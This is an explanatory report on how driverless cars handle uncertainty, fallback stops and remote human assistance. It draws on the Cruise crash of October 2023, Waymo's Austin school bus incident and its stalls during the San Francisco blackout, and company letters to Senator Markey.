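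The method works with any forecasting model and any pattern of errors, since a poor model gets a bigger circle. But it requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. In practice, the new scenes must come from the same mix as the old ones. Strict error rates also require a lot of data. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, engineers need at least 9,999 past cases to get a finite circle.

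Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide when a program with two possible labels should decline to answer. In driving, the labels might be "lane open" and "lane closed". For each label, the program measures how strange the scene would be compared with past examples, and it discards the label if the scene would be too strange. If one label remains, the car can act on it. If both remain, the scene is ambiguous, and if neither does, it is novel.

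The chosen error rate applies to all the sets of labels, not just those the car acts on. Suppose the rate is 5%, so 50 sets in 1,000 leave out the true label. If 400 sets contain both labels, those sets can't be wrong. If no set is empty, the other 600 contain one label each and include all 50 errors, so the car is wrong 8.3% of the time when it acts.

### What happens when conditions change

The guarantee weakens when the mix of scenes changes. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a test on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, in which regions calibrated on straight driving contained the true position only 66.9% of the time on turns, instead of the intended 90%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that coverage falls when the cases in use are harder than those in the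 calibration data. When they are easier, the regions are larger than necessary.

Engineers can add a safety margin to the circle's radius. If they know that a shift will increase forecast errors by at most 0.5 metres, adding 0.5 metres to the radius restores the guarantee. If up to 5% of cases might change in any way, they can base the radius on roughly the 95th percentile of past errors instead of the 90th. Once that share reaches 10%, no finite circle can guarantee 90% coverage.

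These corrections are valid only if the real shift stays within the limit that engineers assumed. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a planner whose guarantee has the same condition. Engineers can estimate this limit for rain or a new city by collecting data in those conditions, but they can't do so for an event that nobody has recorded.

Recalibration has a similar problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks that classify satellite images. Recalibrating one network on clean images barely changed its calibration error on cloudy ones, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. For another network, an ensemble reduced the error by 0.026 at medium levels of image corruption but increased it by 0.027 at the highest level. An output layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud. The numbers may differ for road scenes, but the difficulty is the same, because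 clean calibration data contains no information about how the network behaves in bad conditions.

Current methods can rank familiar situations by difficulty, and some give early warning of unfamiliar ones. None of these results shows that a car can reliably estimate a risk of 1 in 10,000 in conditions its developers did not foresee.

### The fallback sequence

Once the software detects trouble, the car needs a place to stop. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a minimal risk condition need not carry the lowest possible risk, since J3016 defines it only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. J3016 defines terms and is not meant to establish what is safe.

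Cruise planned for five levels of malfunction, which it called degraded states. It published them in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission after the San Francisco crash (Cruise, 2024).

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minor fault that creates no hazard | Works normally until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
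| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Uses the backup system to slow gradually and stop away from high-risk areas such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The safest stopping places usually take the most driving to reach. A car may have to change lanes several times and follow an exit ramp to leave a freeway, but it needs little more than its brakes to stop in its lane. A car that has lost more of its driving ability is therefore more likely to stop somewhere dangerous.

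A car may also need to stop because nobody answers its request for help. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck in this position would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. In a similar letter, the robotaxi company Motional said that if the connection failed during a request, its car would move to a safe position or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, objects that such plans assume the car can reach a safe place without advice. This objection is fair when the car has asked for help because it can't find a way forward, but weaker when the car is already standing at the kerb.

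Regulators tend to require a plan for stopping rather than a particular place to stop. Under California's 2018 deployment rules, manufacturers had to describe how a vehicle would react at the edge of its operating domain. Acceptable answers included handing control to a driver, reaching a minimal risk condition, moving away from the traffic lanes, and continuing to somewhere the vehicle could stop.

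### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in a freeway lane depends on the drivers behind to avoid it. Drivers take about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to research that the engineering firm Exponent reviewed for Cruise. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels 58 to 87 metres before it even begins to slow down.

On a rail crossing, stopping can be worse than driving on with a damaged sensor, since a freight train may need more than a mile to stop. At a fire, a stopped car can block a fire engine or sit on a hose. Koopman notes that Cruise cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency responders before October 2023.

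These cases change the calculation in Chow's rule because stopping is more harmful. If stopping in a freeway lane does 100 times as much harm as stopping on a quiet street, the probability of error above which the car should stop rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Driving slowly to a shoulder and asking for help there may be better, but the car would have to keep moving when its description of the scene may be wrong.

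### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were travelling side by side across Market Street in San Francisco. A woman was walking across the road ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

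| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crossing |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops, with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves forward again |
| 3.8 | A front wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
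| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It comes to a final stop, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent reconstructed these events in its technical analysis, which Cruise published with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise hired both firms, and the technical analysis has many redactions. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients were both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that the two reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. That makes their admissions about the car's errors more believable.

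The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than 30 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she was in its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path, so the robotaxi did not slow down.

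Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have been just early enough. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had to react instantly. Koopman argues that the software should have treated the Nissan collision, about two seconds earlier, as a warning. Exponent accepts that some human drivers would have responded to that collision, but concludes that a reasonable driver would probably still have hit her.

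There is much less dispute about what happened next. The software used tracking data from just before the collision to determine where the impact had occurred. The lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side collision.

The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision, but it was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car would probably have stayed still if it had identified the impact location correctly or if its map had been correct.

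The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera the whole time. The software detected her legs briefly but did not identify or track them. The car stopped because of a simple check that compared wheel speeds and used no information about pedestrians. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. If the car had waited a few seconds, they would have had a chance to tell it to stay put. It had just hit something it treated as a possible pedestrian, and it had lost track of where that object was. The chance that moving would injure somebody was surely well above 1 in 10,000.

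Koopman concludes that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote help and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have chosen an immediate pull-over because the company had faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked traffic. If so, they were reducing a real problem, but in a situation where an error could do far more harm. Exponent states that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

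Cruise's response made the consequences worse for the company. Staff showed regulators a video of the crash, or tried to despite poor internet connections, but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

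### Handing over to a person in the car

Koopman argues that a safety driver in the robotaxi could have prevented the dragging. This is plausible, because the car had stopped and a person would have felt the impact. A handover is much harder when the car is moving and the person has not been watching the road.

Level 3 systems rely on such handovers. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car begins to stop by itself, unless there is a severe failure. At 70 miles an hour, the car travels 313 metres in ten seconds. Its software must therefore detect most problems well in advance and be able to keep driving until the driver is ready.

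Ten seconds is enough for many people, but not everyone. In a simulator experiment published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, and generally took longer if they had been reading a magazine. People respond faster in an emergency, but they may grab the wheel before they understand the traffic around the car. In the research that Exponent reviewed, attentive drivers responded to an expected hazard in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds.

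A Level 3 car still needs a way to stop by itself, because some drivers will be asleep or ill and unable to respond to a handover request. The software also sends no request when it fails to detect its own error. Only someone who is already watching the road, as Level 2 systems require drivers to do, can catch that error.

People are bad at supervising a car that drives itself. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver was not watching the road because she was distracted by her phone.

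Better driving software can make a supervisor's job harder. If a car needs an intervention once every 10,000 miles and averages 25 miles an hour, its supervisor will go about 400 hours between interventions, and must then notice a mistake and correct it within a few seconds.

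## How a remote person advises a stuck vehicle

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while its software does the driving. In remote driving, the person directly controls the steering, braking or speed. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, compares remote assistance to a dispatcher advising a human truck driver. His letter is one of seven that companies sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026.

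Unlike a safety driver, a remote adviser joins each scene partway through and has to understand it within seconds.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a taxi approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software can't determine which lane the cones close, so it sends a question to an operations centre. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the software also sends questions when it could confidently proceed but might benefit from more context.

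The system assigns the question to an available adviser whom Waymo has certified for that type of request. The adviser sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. If a cone appears in the video but not in the picture, the adviser can tell that the software has missed it. The adviser can also rewind the video, which helps if a passing truck has just blocked the view.

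The adviser may only need to answer yes or no, or say which lane the cones close. They can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated scenes, propose a path for it to follow.

The car checks a suggested path against its own sensor data and can reject it or wait before taking it. Waymo's letter describes a video in which a car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the adviser suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so.

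The scene often changes before an adviser replies; a worker might move the cones, for example. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo reports that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an adviser replies. When advice does arrive, it takes seconds on average. Once the car proceeds, the adviser returns to a shared pool and takes the next request from any car. If advice doesn't get the car moving, Waymo may send roadside staff to retrieve it.

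Other companies use similar procedures. In Motional's *Smart Choices*, the robotaxi stops, generates several options and sends them to a person, who can approve one or draw another. It rejects any path over a kerb or across a parking lot, and checks for new pedestrians and vehicles before it moves. May Mobility's advisers can approve a choice outside the vehicle's normal driving behaviour, which may be all that a car stuck behind a parked delivery van needs.

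Remote staff also help after crashes. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica in January 2026, an adviser in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the stopped car to the kerb. This fits Koopman's recommendation, made after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, that a car should wait for remote help before moving. In its letter, however, Waymo describes a system designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed it, but doesn't explain how the car would first check for someone underneath.

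### Seven companies compared

The table combines the letters with figures that some companies later gave to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the adviser.

| Company | Direct control by remote staff | Location of remote staff | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | None | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
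| May Mobility | None | Michigan | 100–140 typical, 500 worst case |
| Motional | None | Nevada | 300 to the adviser, 80 back |
| Nuro | None | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | 2 mph tool, used only in training as of February 2026 | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | None | United States | 333 worst case |

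Tesla is the only one of the seven that acknowledges remote driving on public roads. Its staff can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and only after every other measure has failed. They can also move the car a short distance forward or back, restart its systems or change its destination. Tesla argues that direct control lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

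When a Waymo car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained person can use a tool to prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who plans the movement and who carries it out. In remote assistance, the person may help plan the movement, but the driving system always carries it out. By this test, an adviser who draws a complete path round an obstacle is still assisting, while Tesla's last resort is remote driving. Waymo's tool is borderline, and its classification depends on whether the software can still refuse to move. "Advice" can therefore mean anything from a one-word answer to a complete path, so readers can infer little from the word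 about how much a trip depended on a person.

Companies also choose their own standards for staff. Markey's office found that only Waymo has a substantial share of advisers without US driving licences. About half of Waymo's advisers work in the Philippines and need a Philippine licence, though Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places its cars drive. Markey considers the lack of US licences a safety risk because road rules vary by country. No company has published error rates that would show whether training works as well as requiring a US licence.

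Working hours differ too. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No federal standard covers any of this. In March 2026 Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and announced he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, had already asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's Philippine staff.

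### How often cars need help

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the numbers trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress. Tesla also cited trade secrets. May Mobility argued that its rate changes quickly and that companies count sessions differently, so published figures could mislead. Nuro warned that the operational details Markey had requested could create security risks or compromise privacy.

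Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests isn't a useful measure of its software, since the car resolves most of them alone. That is fair, but Markey had also asked in what proportion of sessions a person changed the car's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure as well, though it would exclude the requests the car resolved without help.

Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, who told Wired that publishing the numbers "would make it clear how not-capable these systems really are". She may be right, but a high rate of requests could also come from caution. Under Chow's rule, a company that lowers the risk at which its cars ask for help will get more requests from the same software. A car may also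 ask very rarely and make many errors when it doesn't ask. The request rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of those errors.

Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by March 2026. Motional credits the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, but it didn't disclose the total number of interactions, so the share could also have fallen because other requests increased. Starting from 90 obstacle requests and 10 others, the share would reach 6% if obstacle requests fell to fewer than one while the others stayed constant, or if the others rose to 1,410 while obstacle requests stayed constant. The first explanation is much more likely, but the percentages alone don't prove it.

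Waymo's staffing limits how much help its advisers can give. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 advisers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which gave more than 400,000 rides and drove more than 4 million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. Divided among all the rides, that is at most 106 seconds per ride, or about 11 seconds per mile. At an average speed of 25 miles an hour, a mile takes 144 seconds, so advisers could be involved for no more than about 7% of the driving time, which is too little for them to be secretly driving the fleet.

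The same numbers don't show how often cars request help. If advisers spent half their time answering requests that took 10 seconds each, there would be about five requests per ride. If they spent a tenth of their time on 30-second requests, there would be about one for every three rides. No adviser watches 43 cars at once, even though 70 advisers for 3,000 vehicles is about 43 vehicles each. A weekly average also doesn't show whether 70 people are enough when many cars request help at once, as they did during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

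### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7.55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

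Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The stopped Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. An adviser in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

Some news reports claim more than the NTSB does. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters story, states that the passing vehicles prompted the Waymo to ask its question. The NTSB gives the order of events but not the reason for the question. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) presents human error as a finding, but the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. When the NTSB opened the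 investigation in January, it expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to the investigation. Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month before the Oltorf Street incident, and NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of its vehicles in November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

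The adviser's answer was wrong, and nobody has publicly explained why. Markey's office asked whether the adviser had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The adviser worked in Michigan, so the Philippine centres were not involved. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds is also unlikely to explain the error, because the bus had been displaying its signals long enough for several cars to pass. Three of those cars drove between the Waymo and the bus, and may have blocked the camera's view of the stop arms at times.

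The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. An adviser who wasn't sure about the lights might still have answered "Yes" if the question had been "Should the car stay where it is?" A "Can't tell" option would have let the car wait for a clearer view.

The outcome also depends on how the software combines an answer with its own evidence. Suppose the car estimates a 90% chance that a bus's signals are active, and advisers answer this type of question correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

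(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083,

or about 8%. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a little longer, the car should move only when that chance is below 0.1%. One answer from a very reliable adviser isn't nearly enough. A second "No" from another adviser would lower the chance to just under 0.1%, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same blocked camera view might both be wrong. Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs such answers, so this calculation shows how a car could guard against a wrong answer, and may not match what happened in Austin.

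All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In his report, Markey argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. Waymo's assurance was worded more narrowly. Five weeks after the incident, it wrote that its system "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe". A car can use its own sensors to check a path for cyclists, kerbs and other vehicles, but it is much harder for it to check the answer to a factual question it asked because it was unsure. In Austin, the road ahead was probably clear enough to drive along, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

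The case also complicates the distinction between uncertainty and silent error. The software was unsure, so it correctly stopped the car and requested help. The wrong answer then led to an error that the software no longer had any basis for flagging.

### Judging a scene through cameras

Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A driver builds it over the whole approach to a junction. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue that theories developed for people inside cars don't fully apply to remote operators, and that companies must design remote workstations to make up for the difference.

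*Introducing ROADS* (2025) lists the lack of sound and bodily sensation among the main difficulties of working with a vehicle remotely. Zoox's advisers can hear the sound the vehicle picks up, while Motional's have access only to exterior cameras and sensors.

A prepared question can also narrow what a person looks for. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Mutzenich and colleagues avoided fixed questions for this reason. They showed ten people eight videos of driving on different types of road. When each video stopped, the participants described in their own words what was happening and what might happen next. Ten people are too few to show how accurate remote advisers are, but companies could adapt the method. They could show the Oltorf Street video to two groups, ask one Waymo's question and ask the other to describe the scene, then compare how many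 people in each group mentioned the stop arms.

Most of the other research tests how easy the tools are to use. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) reports favourable ratings from 34 people with the professional background that German law requires for supervising Level 4 vehicles. They worked on typical scenarios in a simulator, so the study does not measure how often they would misjudge an unusual scene. In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), Tener and Lanir designed a prototype with 175 screens in which a person selects high-level commands and the car handles the detailed manoeuvres.

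The form of the command can affect performance. *Introducing ROADS* compares three ways for a person to guide up to four vehicles at once through road works. The 23 participants resolved the fewest requests when they had to guide a vehicle along its trajectory. This supports using higher-level advice when staff have several requests to handle, though a request resolved quickly may not be resolved correctly. Waymo assesses its staff on both correctness and handling time. A company that puts too much weight on speed could encourage people to answer before they are sure.

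Somebody could also watch what the car does with the advice. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a procedure in which the adviser confirms a path, monitors the car as it drives that path, and can intervene if something goes wrong. Waymo's adviser returns to the pool once the car proceeds. Staying connected for another ten seconds might have given the adviser in Austin a second look at the bus, but would also increase staff time per request. Having someone watch the whole fleet would probably not be a good substitute. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) questions whether a person who monitors many vehicles would know enough about any one of them to intervene.

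Remote driving demands more from a person than giving advice does, because the car acts on every steering movement. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 times a safety driver in Las Vegas had to step in because of a remote driver's performance. These cases show why companies prefer remote advice when there is no safety driver in the car to correct a mistake, though the number doesn't give a failure rate.

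### Whether delay matters

Delay affects remote driving much more than remote assistance. Suppose a signal takes 150 milliseconds each way and a remote driver is controlling a car at 30 miles an hour. If a child steps into the road, the car travels 4 metres before it can start braking, even if the driver reacts instantly. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour, it travels 1.3 metres. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but the office found no research or federal standard that sets a dangerous level for remote assistance.

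Most of the delay in remote assistance is the time a person takes to think. If an adviser studies the scene for five seconds, the information behind the answer is about 5.3 seconds old when the answer reaches the car from a US centre, and about 5.5 seconds old when it comes from the Philippines. A cyclist riding at 5 metres a second would have moved about 26.5 metres with the US adviser and 27.5 metres with the Philippine one, so the car has to check for the cyclist again in both cases.

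Markey and Waymo also disagree about the effect of distance. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters much more, and notes that its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey replies that Waymo's own figures show a longer delay from abroad. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so 1,000 miles adds only 8 milliseconds. The Philippines is about 11,000 kilometres from California, which adds at least 55 milliseconds. Distance therefore accounts for at least half of the extra 100 milliseconds from abroad, but that extra time is small compared with the adviser's thinking time.

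An average delay also doesn't show how long the worst delays are. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier findings that remote drivers cope better with a short, steady delay than with one that varies a lot. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) cites work showing that delays on commercial 5G networks can vary widely. An adviser can wait for a frozen picture to recover, but may not notice when the picture is a few seconds out of date. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi wouldn't act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality. That safeguard depends on the car detecting the conflict, so it works better for a pedestrian who has stepped into the path than for a signal that the software was already unsure about.

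## When many vehicles need help at once, or advice is not enough

A car usually waits seconds for a remote adviser, but it waits much longer if every adviser is busy. Companies can plan their staffing because cars normally need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. But a power cut or a big public event can cause hundreds of cars to need help at once for the same reason. Sometimes no advice gets a car moving, and a person has to go and move it.

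### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected more than 130,000 residents, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first send an adviser a request to confirm that it can go, and it stays where it is until the answer arrives. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

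The details come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, one by Waymo (2026) and the other SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). SFMTA's filing draws on the records of the city's fire, police and 911 services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2.20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
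| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5.28 p.m. | Staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5.43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
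| 6–8 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, an average of about two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and in which the car met the state's definition of one that can't proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that the total includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), misreported the figure as 1,500 stalled cars.

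More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but that figure would include a car that blocked a street for 40 minutes before driving away. Waymo has not told the city how long the stops lasted or where they happened. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo released the number three weeks later.

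The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the real numbers were higher because its staff were too busy to record everything. It also accepts that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

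### How a queue forms

A simple example shows how a backlog like this can develop. It uses 70 advisers, because Waymo said in February 2026 that it had that many on duty at any time. All the other inputs are assumptions.

Suppose 800 cars are driving in the blackout area and all 70 advisers are answering their requests. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so the advisers can give 140 answers a minute. Each car drives for three minutes, reaches a dark signal, asks for advice, and waits for an answer.

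If an adviser were always free, each car would make a request every 3.5 minutes, and the fleet would make 229 a minute. The advisers can handle only 140 a minute, so a queue grows until the time cars spend waiting reduces their requests to that rate. Each car then makes a request every 800/140 = 5.7 minutes. It drives for three of those minutes and stands still for the other 2.7, so at any moment 140 × 2.7, or about 380 cars, are stopped.

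| Driving time between requests | Answers per minute | Time per request | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 76 | 30 seconds | 38 |
| 6 minutes | 123 | 30 seconds | 62 |
| 5 minutes | 140 | 43 seconds | 100 |
| 3 minutes | 140 | 2.7 minutes | 380 |
| 1 minute | 140 | 4.7 minutes | 660 |

The table doesn't account for requests that happen to arrive close together, which would cause some short waits even in the first two rows. The queue becomes serious once cars request help more often than about every five minutes. A threshold like this could explain why Waymo noticed few problems for the first five hours and then had a backlog within an hour, but the company hasn't published its request rates.

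With three minutes between requests, Waymo would need 114 advisers to prevent the queue, or advisers would have to answer in 17 seconds instead of 30. On an ordinary day, 70 advisers could be plenty. Suppose 3,000 cars in several cities each ask for help every 30 minutes, for unrelated reasons. They make 100 requests a minute on average, and the number would rarely exceed 130 by chance. In the blackout, about a quarter as many cars try to make more than twice as many requests a minute, because they all have the same problem.

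The queue can also delay cars in other cities. If another 2,200 cars there keep asking for help every 30 minutes, and the same advisers serve everyone in order, each request takes about seven minutes, and cars would stand still even where every traffic light works.

### The software change

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small. After the blackout, it set up an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It also gave them a way to mark a region as blacked out and so inform the cars of the power cut. Product director Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

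When the car has been told about the outage, it can rely more on its own observation. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day, and the software mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one. When it reports a dark signal, there is a 9% chance that the light is actually working. Asking is sensible, because a car that treats a red light as a four-way stop could drive into crossing traffic. During a blackout in which nine signals in ten are dark, the same report is wrong about once in 90,000 times. If the car should ask only when the chance of error exceeds 1 in 10,000, it should now treat the signal as a four-way stop without asking.

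This repair should work well for power cuts if someone marks the right region quickly. It doesn't help when the vehicles' shared problem has another cause.

### Waymo's account and its critics

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that Waymo may have managed its queue of requests badly, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of advisers alone. If five Waymos are lined up at a dark signal, an answer to the fifth car is useless until the first four have moved. By then the traffic has changed, and the car may have to request help again. Advisers would clear the street sooner by starting with the car in front. Waymo later told the supervisors that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems, according to a hearing summary by the county transportation authority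 (SFCTA).

Smith also considered whether the outage had cut the cars' wireless connections, or whether the cars had rejected the advice. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that other experts also suspected lost mobile service. Waymo's explanation fits the published figures better. Its advisers received a surge of requests, and nearly all the cars eventually drove on. Poor connections may still have delayed some of them.

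The car was in the firefighters' way at 2.20 p.m., so a backlog that began around 5 p.m. can't explain it. The backlog also doesn't excuse the failure of Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The line had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

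Philip Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He told Axios that it was a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as the power supply, so advice might not reach the cars. They would have to find somewhere harmless to stop on their own, while many people might need the same streets to escape.

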